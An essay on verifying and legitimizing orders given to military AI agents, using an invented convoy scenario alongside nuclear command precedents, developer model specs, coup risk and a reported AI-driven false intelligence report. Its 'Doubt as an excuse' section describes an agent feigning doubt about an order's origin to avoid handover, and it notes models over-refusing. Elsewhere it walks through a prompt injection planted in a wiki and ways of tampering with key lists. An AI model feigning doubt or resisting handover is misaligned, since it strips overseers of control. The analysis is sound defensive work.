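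The rule must also cover changes to the list of approvers. Stryker's attackers created new administrator accounts, and an intruder who can do that can also provide the second approval. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organizations to require a second administrator's approval for changing administrators' roles and for erasing devices. It also recommended using phishing-resistant login methods and giving each role only the permissions it needs.

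Two signatures take up twice as much space in a radio message as one. Threshold signing schemes such as FROST, which Syed and colleagues discuss, avoid this by giving each officer a share of one key, so that any two shares can produce a single signature. But that signature doesn't show which two officers took part, so the brigade would need a separate record of who approved the order.

### Two officers and a sealed code

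The US military applied the same principle to nuclear weapons long before AI agents existed. It sends launch orders as Emergency Action Messages, which have a fixed format and use cryptography to prevent forgery and alteration. In a Minuteman missile launch center, the two officers on duty then follow this procedure:

1. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
2. They take out a sealed authenticator, an envelope containing a code, and compare this with the code in the message. Both must agree that the order is valid.
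3. Each officer puts a launch key into a separate slot, and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
4. A crew in another launch center must also verify the code and turn its two keys.

Launching a missile requires four officers, so one who is corrupt or mistaken can't do it alone. If each officer were unreachable 10% of the time, this rule would block 34% of genuine orders, but the Air Force avoids most of this risk by keeping crews on duty together.

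The sealed authenticator lets the crew check the order without relying on the sender's voice or manner. Unlike a stored public key, the code would help anyone who read it in advance to forge a message, so no officer can open the safe alone.

The president authenticates a launch order by reading a prearranged code from a plastic card to the Pentagon's command center. The National Security Agency generates new codes every day, which limits the value of a stolen card. The two-person rule protects against a rogue member of a launch crew, but the president needs no second person's approval to order a launch, so the rule doesn't prevent the rightful commander from misusing that authority.

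The Air Force also requires each member of a two-person team to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. Bybit's signers could not do this because the interface hid what they were signing. Two copies of one language model would probably fail the requirement too, since a planted instruction that works on one copy is likely to work on the other.

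## What should an AI do with an order it cannot verify?

Every safeguard against a thief can also stop a genuine order. Suppose convoy 7 has left under order 412 when a shell destroys the major's signing device. Ten minutes later, the major calls the convoy agent over a bad radio link, with no signature: "convoy 7, turn back, the bridge is down".

The agent can err by obeying a forged order or by refusing a genuine one. A customer whose payment is wrongly blocked by a bank can try again tomorrow, but a commander whose order is refused in war may not get a second try, because the enemy jams radios, kills officers and destroys the devices that hold their keys. Genuine orders are therefore hardest to verify during an attack, which is also when they tend to matter most. Having spare officers who can sign orders helps, as the 2-of-3 rule showed, but only if the agent already has the keys needed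 to verify their signatures.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced this problem for decades. They want a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. But each lock added to prevent unauthorized use is another part that can break, or another code that can go missing, when the order is real.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered PALs for US nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, when US officials worried that a host government or an invading army might seize the weapons. The military long resisted PALs, partly because it feared that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis.

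PALs prevent unauthorized use at the risk of blocking a genuine order, because the weapon stays locked if the code doesn't reach the crew. Later types also shut down after several wrong codes, so an intruder who gets ten guesses at a 12-digit code has a one in 100 billion chance of success. But an intruder who only wants to disable the weapon can enter wrong codes on purpose.

Meeting the "always" requirement then depends on getting the code to the crew in time, and commanders have looked for ways around that. In 1950, before PALs existed, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command privately arranged to take control of the stored bombs if an attack cut contact with the president. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, later said that the same command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would never lack them, and that launch checklists included the zeros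 until 1977. If he was right, the codes gave no real protection against an unauthorized launch. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, but that doesn't quite settle what the code was.

Erring on the side of refusing an unverified order makes sense for a nuclear weapon, because one unauthorized explosion is far worse than one weapon among thousands failing to work. It is less obviously right for trucks carrying ammunition to soldiers under attack.

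### Why most rejected orders may be genuine

Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is a forgery, and the brigade has a check that catches 99% of forgeries but also rejects 1% of genuine orders. Out of 100,000 orders, the check would give:

| | Total | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

- P(genuine | rejected) = 999 ÷ (999 + 99) ≈ 91%

Orders that pass the check are reliable, since only about one in 99,000 is a forgery. But genuine orders are so much more common than forgeries that wrongly rejecting 1% of them produces ten times as many rejections as the forgeries do. An officer who assumes a rejected order came from the enemy will be wrong nine times out of ten.

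In a signed system, the 1% of genuine orders rejected would result from a drifted clock, a replacement key that never reached the agent, or a message garbled by radio, since a signature check doesn't reject properly signed orders at random. Voice matching and a model's own judgment can have much higher error rates.

Whether the agent should refuse a rejected order depends on what each error costs. With these figures, refusing does less harm on average if:

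- 99 × cost of obeying a forgery > 999 × cost of refusing a genuine order

Refusing an unverified order makes sense only if obeying a forgery would do about ten times as much harm as refusing a genuine order. An order to open fire on a village clearly meets that condition, but an order to turn back from a broken bridge may not, so automatically refusing every unverified order would be a poor rule.

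The 91% also depends on how often the enemy forges orders:

| Orders that are forged | Rejected orders that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

The agent doesn't know which row applies, and that can change within an hour. If the brigade's officers get into the habit of approving rejected orders because most turn out to be genuine, forging orders also becomes worthwhile.

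Confirming orders through a second channel avoids much of this guesswork. Suppose an officer phones the supposed sender of each rejected order on a number stored in advance. The officer reaches the real sender of a genuine order 90% of the time, and 1% of forgers fool the officer. The AI then blocks about 100 genuine orders instead of 999, but obeys about two forgeries instead of one. A brigade that sends 200 orders a day would need roughly two calls a day.

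People who are asked to confirm everything stop paying attention, so phoning about all 200 orders would be safer only in theory. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking about trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The second channel also has to fail independently of the first. If jamming garbled the order, a call over the same radio won't get through either.

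### What the trucks do in the meantime

While the agent waits for an answer, convoy 7 still has to be somewhere. The usual advice in computer security is to fail closed, which means refusing to act when a check fails or can't finish. The brigade has other options:

| Policy | What convoy 7 does | How an adversary can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Halts until a verified order arrives | Jam the radio when the trucks are in the open |
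| Continue the last verified order | Drives on toward the north bridge | Block the order that cancels the trip |
| Return to a safe state | Goes back to the depot | Jam the radio whenever a convoy sets out |
| Ask through another channel | Slows down while the agent calls the operations officer | Jam both channels, or impersonate the officer |

Failing closed is simple for a payment, which either goes through or doesn't, but it is ambiguous for moving trucks. If the agent refuses only the order to turn back, it keeps carrying out order 412, and the trucks keep heading for a broken bridge. If the gate instead blocks every further action, the trucks may stop on a road the enemy can see.

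"Safe" is just as hard to define, since the depot may come under fire after the trucks leave. An adversary who can falsify the convoy's GPS position might even choose where it ends up when it tries to return. Operators of small drones face a milder version of this problem. The PX4 autopilot lets them decide in advance whether a drone that loses its radio link should hover, land or fly home.

The best policy changes during the trip, so the major could sign a set of fallback instructions as part of order 412:

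- Before departure: stay at the depot.
- On north road: drive to the last village before the river, wait there, and ask for news through a second channel.
- On the bridge: finish crossing.
- After 18:00: go to the nearest parking area on a fixed list.

An adversary with a jammer can trigger these instructions but can't change them, so jamming alone can force only outcomes that the major has accepted. In this case the trucks would stop in the village, even though the agent never verified that the bridge was down.

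OpenAI included something similar in its 2025 rules. An agent's agreed "scope of autonomy" must contain a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. The agent should also prepare for a sudden interruption before an irreversible step, for example by making a backup. A timer suits software better than trucks, which also need a place to stop.

The brigade can plan for a commander's death in the same way, by signing a list of successors before the operation. If the agent has received no valid order from the major for, say, six hours, it could start accepting orders signed with the deputy commander's key. Jamming the major's communications would then transfer control of the convoy to another authorized officer.

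### Should a stop order need less proof?

The brigade could require strong proof for orders to act but accept weak proof for orders to stop. A bystander who sees a truck about to hit a child has no signing key and no time to find someone who has one. A mistaken stop usually delays the work by minutes, while nobody can undo a mistaken attack. A low standard for stopping also protects people from the agent if it has misunderstood its orders or is pursuing something nobody ordered.

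An enemy may want only to stop the force. If any voice on the radio can halt a truck, the enemy can halt every convoy in the sector just before an attack without stealing a key or capturing a bridge, then repeat the message whenever the convoys start to move. A forged order to cease fire could be as deadly for an air defense battery as a forged order to shoot.

The wording of an order also doesn't show how dangerous it is. "Stop evading", "stop escorting convoy 7" and "stop checking signatures" are all orders to stop, but each increases the risk. The lower standard should therefore apply only where stopping leads to a state that the brigade has already judged safe.

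A compromise is to let an unsigned stop order pause the mission but not end it. Suppose the agent responds to such an order by pausing for ten minutes at the next safe place and calling headquarters, but does this at most twice per trip. Forged stop orders can then delay convoy 7 by 20 minutes in total, and only a signed order can hold it for longer.

Under this limit, if a shepherd waves the trucks down to warn of an ambush and the agent can't reach headquarters, the convoy will still drive on after ten minutes. Even with the limit, an enemy that pauses 50 convoys at once may need only 20 minutes, so somebody has to watch for pauses across the whole force. A physical stop button on each truck is harder to abuse on a large scale, because the enemy would have to send a person to every truck. For weapons that defend people, the brigade may have to require a signature for "stop" as well.

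### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec has a chain of command, which ranks instructions by source. In the 2025 edition, a message has the authority of the role it arrives in, and tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. OpenAI issued a new edition on October 29, 2026, but the chain of command is essentially unchanged, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A user who claims to speak for OpenAI therefore still has only a user's authority.

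If the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to "err on the side of asking the user for confirmation or clarification" before any potentially costly action. In one example, a user sends an agent to a company wiki for new security procedures, but an adversary has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The agent should notice these instructions and ask the user before following either.

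Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes similar examples from the new edition. An agent with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 should still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. If a user who has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets tries to order a chocolate cake, the model asks them to confirm and orders it if they do. This check can help the user resist an impulse, but it wouldn't stop an impostor at the user's keyboard, who would also confirm.

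The new edition may make impostors slightly more dangerous in another way. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the rule about controlling side effects is now a user-level principle. It used to be a root rule, which nobody in the conversation could override. Now a user, or anyone who passes for the user, can explicitly set it aside.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) plays the same role for Claude. It asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinize requests that unlock behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. This asymmetry makes sense in a chat, where Claude would usually be more careful if any user asked, so an impostor gains little by claiming authority. The same reasoning does not apply to a convoy, because a stranger has no right to slow it down.

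Both companies also address the possibility that the wrong people have taken control. In its new edition, OpenAI tells the model to support correction and shutdown and to flag any evidence of compromised oversight, thezvi reports. Anthropic goes further and tells Claude to withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its usual principals have lost control, for example because somebody has stolen the model. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown.

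It is sensible for a stolen chatbot to become passive, since the thief then gets nothing useful from it. But a convoy agent that becomes passive because it wrongly concludes it has been stolen makes the second of the two errors, refusing legitimate orders. An adversary who can't steal the agent might fake signs of theft so that it disables itself.

A military unit can't assume that Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's new Spec applies to its own system. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

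### Doubt as an excuse

An agent that decides for itself whether an order is authentic can also call an unwelcome order fake. Suppose training gave the convoy agent a strong tendency to finish its deliveries, and the major orders it to hand convoy 7 over to another system. The agent replies that it can't confirm where the order came from and will continue for now. A properly cautious agent would write the same thing about an order that looked forged, so the major can learn almost nothing from the reply about which kind of agent wrote it.

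Even an honest agent might give less weight to evidence that an order is authentic when the order conflicts with what the agent is already doing, as people often do.

Anthropic tries to limit the damage by telling Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". But the rule covers only oversight by "appropriately sanctioned humans", and the agent is unsure whether the sender is one of them. A model that wrongly concludes that the major is an impostor could also conclude that ignoring the major's stop order doesn't break the rule.

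Officers could check for convenient doubt by comparing an agent's responses to orders with the same proof of origin. Suppose it questions 2% of routine orders but 12% of orders that reduce its role. That gap alone doesn't prove convenient doubt, because unusual orders are more likely to be forgeries, and OpenAI's wiki example rewards a model for being suspicious of requests on a page. The comparison would be fairer if it included equally rare orders that expand the agent's role. If the agent accepts those and questions only the ones that reduce its role, rarity can't explain the difference. A model that recognizes the test could still behave better during it.

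A model can also doubt whether an order has real consequences. According to thezvi, OpenAI's new edition tells the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, which limits its use of this doubt as an excuse.

Evidence that models mistake genuine instructions for attacks is indirect. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in the tests of CaMeL, and GPT-5-Mini refused needlessly more often when its training against injections left out harmless requests that looked forbidden. Such refusals are common enough that a model could use doubt as an excuse to avoid an order it disliked without anyone noticing, though neither result shows a model doing this.

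The brigade can reduce the problem by having something other than the model decide whether an order is authentic. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but accepts that rules work better where errors are severe or where flexibility would invite manipulation, and both conditions hold here. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on restrictions outside the model.

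With a verifier outside the model, an order can have three outcomes:

- The check fails. Software holds the order, whatever the model thinks of it.
- The check succeeds and the model carries out the order.
- The check succeeds and the model doesn't carry out the order. The log then shows that it refused an authenticated order, and it can't blame a bad signature.

The gate can block an action but can't make the model perform one, so in the third case somebody still has to drive the trucks. Stop orders might be the kind the agent has most reason to doubt, but they are easier to enforce because the agent doesn't have to judge them. The verifier can send a valid one directly to the gate, which then cuts off the routing tool and has the trucks follow the fallback instructions in order 412.

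Sometimes the agent will have good reason to suspect an order that passes verification. A thief using stolen credentials can send such orders, but the agent may notice that they send every truck toward the enemy. It should be able to request a short hold, state its reasons, and have an officer other than the sender decide. If nobody decides within ten minutes, the software could pass the order to a human dispatcher, so that the agent can delay a genuine order but not cancel it.

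## What does an authenticated order leave unsettled?

Suppose nobody has stolen a key. The real major signs a new order, number 430, telling the agent to send convoy 7 with ammunition to a battalion at a certain map reference by 20:00. The order passes every technical check because the signature verifies, the order is current, and the major has authority over the convoy. The battalion has surrounded the national parliament as part of a coup, but the agent has no information about this and sends the ammunition.

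Short key lifetimes and revocation protect the major's authority against thieves, but they don't protect anyone against the major.

### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, while training to launch Minuteman missiles, US Air Force Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The sealed code in the crew's safe doesn't settle this, because an insane president can still read the right code from a card.

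The Air Force took Hering off the course. He got no answer that satisfied him and asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable leadership. When he appealed, the Air Force told a board of inquiry that the officer who carries out a launch order doesn't need to know whether the order is lawful. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being and his commission obliged him to do right by the country. The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

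People still disagree about what Hering would have done if ordered to launch. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had always put conditions on turning his key. Hering insisted that he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience, and that he only wanted to know what checks existed on the president's decision.

Beyond authentication, there are few checks on a US president's order to launch nuclear weapons. The president may consult any, all or none of the available advisers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, and the defense secretary doesn't confirm the order. Advisers can only try to talk the president out of it. A speaker quoted in NTI's *Risky Business* said that no statute requires the president to consult a lawyer first, and that launch crews verify the president's identity but not the legality of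 the order. The speaker added that crews probably lack the time, information, qualifications and authority to judge whether it is legal.

The US nuclear system therefore authenticates the commander very carefully but leaves it almost entirely to the commander to judge whether an order is legitimate. Hering noticed this gap, but a convoy agent would question an order's legitimacy only if somebody had trained it to.

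### What happens when nobody can refuse

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why this matters more when machines replace soldiers. Anyone planning a coup today has to win over enough soldiers. Soldiers in stable democracies rarely go along, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. AI systems that obey a single leader would remove that obstacle. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

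Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a general orders 500 soldiers to occupy the parliament, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. Then suppose the general sends 500 robots that run copies of one model, which has a 5% chance of refusing. The copies will probably all decide the same way:

- P(all 500 soldiers obey) = 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 billion
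- P(all 500 robots obey) ≈ 0.95

Real soldiers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent. The 25 or so who refuse may not be enough to stop a coup, but they can warn people. Convoy 7 still has this protection as long as it has human drivers, because they would see the parliament through the windshield.

A military could build overly loyal machines without anyone intending a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which prevails when the two conflict. In the terms of the instruction hierarchy, the robots have two unranked principals at the top. They then carry out some illegal orders.

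Forethought is describing systems that can fully replace soldiers, which it considered far beyond the AI of April 2025. Its proposed safeguards, which it calls preliminary, include:

- Developers train military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it.
- Small groups of autonomous weapons answer to different junior officers, so that a general can use many of them only by going through people.
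- Alternatively, a large group of weapons acts only when several senior officials approve, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and possibly a court that can veto unlawful orders.
- Autonomous weapons never fire on the country's own citizens.
- The military buys from several independent AI developers, in case one has built in a secret loyalty.
- People hold a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment.

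The first of these requires the AI to decide what is lawful. Dividing command among officers or requiring several approvals instead brings back people who can refuse, and the AI only has to count signatures.

### The case for strict obedience

Many people besides generals would object to the first safeguard, because a machine that refuses orders from elected leaders weakens democratic control of the armed forces. At a 2017 hearing, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard a similar argument that only the elected president, and no general or defense secretary, may order the use of nuclear weapons, because that use must be subject to political control.

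An AI that judges legality will also make mistakes. As Brookings (2020) summarizes it, the law of war allows force only for a legitimate military purpose, requires armies to tell military targets from civilians, and forbids harm out of proportion to the military advantage. An agent that sees only a map reference and a deadline can't apply any of these rules. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse only those they know to be unlawful, but The Cipher Brief points out that whether an order is lawful is a legal matter.

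The June memorandum NSPM-11 bars unlawful domestic surveillance, but the president, Congress and the courts have argued for decades over which surveillance is lawful, as Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) notes. If an AI were trained to refuse unlawful surveillance, it or its developer would have to take a side in that dispute.

Letting an agent judge whether orders are lawful also gives adversaries a new way to manipulate it. Forethought concedes that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. An enemy could also plant a fake court ruling in the convoy agent's files to make it refuse a lawful order to move. An agent that checks only signatures and limits can ignore legal arguments.

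The last objection is that the model's developer, an unelected company, would have a kind of veto over the armed forces. The developer decides how much legal doubt justifies a refusal, and that decision applies to every copy in every unit.

NSPM-11 supports this last objection. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, this means a company can't withdraw a model from military use even if it has safety concerns. The article connects the rule to the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, a provision Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in their assessment of the memo.

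That provision weakens Forethought's hope that contract terms would survive a power-seeking leader because a government can't rewrite them alone. Under the memo, a company that insists on such terms risks losing its contracts.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to operate within the law, defines the chain of command by its lawful objective, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It doesn't tell anyone to build an AI that obeys unlawful orders. But it relies on commanders to make the legal judgment, and that arrangement fails when the commander is breaking the law.

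The case for obedience is convincing against letting an AI weigh legal arguments about every order. It is much less convincing against letting an AI refuse to shoot prisoners, since the law already expects a private to refuse. It hardly applies to the proposal to require several human approvals, because under it the AI makes no legal judgment. An agent could refuse the few orders that are unlawful on any reading, send doubtful ones to a military lawyer, and carry out the rest.

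But none of this would have stopped order 430. Its text mentions ammunition, a battalion and a map reference, all of which are routine. The agent could recognize the coup only if it knew what is at that location and what the battalion is doing there.

### An honest order based on a false report

A commander can also give a harmful order in good faith. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military made plans to act on it.

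Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells the CNN story, gives the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
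4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

The account relies on unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the intelligence answered CNN's questions.

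If the officer in charge had signed an order to board, the signature would have been genuine and the order would have passed authentication. By all accounts the analyst was real and worked for the command, and nobody altered the report or replayed an old one. But the valid signature would have been no evidence about the cargo, because the officer would have read the same report and signed just as readily whether the cargo was dangerous or harmless.

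Signing the report as well would have shown which analyst issued it, but not where the analyst got the claim. The standard format may even have hidden the claim's origin, because decision-makers are used to trusting documents that look that way. A more useful record would list the documents behind each claim and mark any chatbot conclusion that no person had checked. An officer who saw that mark next to "nuclear components" would have had a reason to open the manifest.

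More experienced analysts eventually caught the mistake by checking the underlying information, according to the Indian Express, which also drew on CNN. It adds that one source knew of similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, and that some officials felt AI was increasing the pressure to share information quickly. The checking that saved the ship took time, and the military hopes AI will make its work faster.

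This failure didn't require an enemy, but an enemy could cause it deliberately by falsifying a manifest. The poisoned map that sent convoy 7 down mill road works in the same way, except that with a false manifest, the false information reaches the commander first, and the gate then enforces the commander's mistaken order exactly as given.

### Who controls the list of commanders

Every signature check depends on the brigade's stored list of public keys, so an insider with permission to edit that list can change whose orders the agent accepts. Suppose a colonel at headquarters who manages the list replaces the public key of the major, who is the logistics officer, with the colonel's own. The agent now rejects the major's orders and accepts the colonel's, because it identifies the logistics officer by the key in that entry. The colonel doesn't need to forge a signature or alter the verifier's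 code.

The model's standing instructions need the same protection. If they tell the agent to take routing orders from the brigade's logistics officer, anyone who can edit that line can name a different principal. A gate would still block actions that lack the right signature, but the model would plan for, advise and report to the wrong person. According to a 2026 argument, an attacker might also use further training to redirect a model's learned deference to someone else, without changing any document. Whether this would work is an open question.

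According to Brookings, US law sets a default chain of command, from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commands, but also lets the president create other chains. An agent whose list of commanders is frozen to prevent tampering would refuse orders from commanders whom the president had lawfully appointed. If the list instead changes whenever the president's staff send an update, the president can bypass any officer who refuses an order. Deciding whether to accept an update can therefore be a legal question.

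The brigade could make quiet changes harder with two rules:

- A new key works only after two separate institutions have signed it and 24 hours have passed.
- One officer can suspend a key immediately, but the suspension ends after 24 hours unless a second institution confirms it.

The second rule exists because removing a key can also change the commander. Under the succession plan for order 412, the deputy takes over if the agent receives no valid order from the major for six hours. A disloyal deputy could take command by getting the major's key suspended and waiting. A single suspension lasts long enough for this to work, so the succession plan should also require a second approval when the cause is a suspended key rather than a lost radio link.

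These rules need a second list, naming the institutions that may change the first list. A third list, of who may change the second, would have the same problem. Eventually the system has to rely on people guarding a key or a machine, and the most the designers can do is make sure those people don't all answer to the same boss.

Inspectors can at least use stored hashes to check that each truck carries the approved key list and standing instructions. Forethought suggests also hashing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. This would expose later retraining but not a loyalty built in during the original training.

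NSPM-11 protects the list of principals from companies and foreign adversaries, since changing it would presumably count as a material modification. But the memo requires only the federal government's approval and doesn't specify which official gives it. An official with the power to approve changes could install a new list of commanders and still comply with the memo.

### How much of legitimacy software can check

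Some requirements of a legitimate order are easy to express as rules:

| Requirement | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The office has this power | Whether the place, time, cargo and quantity are within signed limits | Whether the order serves the purpose for which the office has the power |
| Another institution agrees | Whether its signature is valid | Whether the second signer examined the case freely |
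| Somebody can review the order later | Whether the order is in a log that inspectors hold | Whether the reasons in the log were good ones |
| The use of force is lawful | Whether the target is outside listed no-strike areas | Whether the target is military and the harm proportionate |

Limits on scope are the easiest to enforce, but someone has to identify them first. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes deriving them from an AI's mistakes. The military would test the AI on questions based on its real job and collect the wrong answers. It would then list the permissions the AI would need to act on those answers and remove any that the right answers don't require.

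Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps handle classified documents. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks it to summarize notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines in the notes have no classification marking. The AI might add markings by itself or include the unmarked lines in the summary. They would remove its permission to do either, but would rightly still let it suggest markings for a person to confirm.

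The paper works through one invented question and doesn't measure how much harm the method prevents. The method also finds only errors that the test questions bring out. But the brigade could still use the method to test the convoy agent. If the agent agrees in a test to deliver ammunition to an unfamiliar address in the capital, the brigade could remove its permission to send ammunition anywhere except listed depots. The gate would then block Order 430 even if the agent didn't recognize a coup. It would also block an honest order to supply soldiers defending the parliament, unless someone outside the brigade could approve an exception.

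A second signature from another institution could supply that approval. Requiring two officers in one brigade to sign protects against a stolen key, but both may answer to the general who is planning the coup. Nuclear command offers a partial precedent. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, almost all nuclear-armed states claim to have some form of two-person rule, and many give an important role to a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff, though the United States does not. The second signature may add little protection if the leader can dismiss that official. A court or legislature would be more independent but slower.

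*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes American proposals to require several people to take part in a nuclear launch. To deal with the delay, most of them treat a first strike differently from a response to an attack already under way. The same distinction would suit military AI. An order to begin an operation could require a signature from outside the armed forces, while an air defense system under fire could act on its commander's order alone.

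Somebody then has to decide when the country is under attack. If a general can set that status alone, the general can also waive the second signature. A false report could also remove that requirement without anyone intending harm, as nearly happened with the Chinese ship. The emergency status should therefore expire within hours and cover only defensive actions. A gate can enforce these limits, though whether a particular strike is defensive will often be a matter of judgment.

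The second signer also needs access to the evidence. If boarding the ship had required State Department approval, and officials there had read only the finished intelligence report, they might well have signed. To check the report, they would have needed the manifest and enough time to read it.

Logging orders takes less work than requiring a second signature and doesn't delay them. The gate can record every order before acting on it, along with every change to the key list, and send a copy to inspectors outside the military. This would probably discourage a major who wants to divert fuel for profit. It would do less to discourage a leader who expects to control the inspectors soon, so the copies should go to more than one institution, and someone there has to read them while the order is still being carried out.
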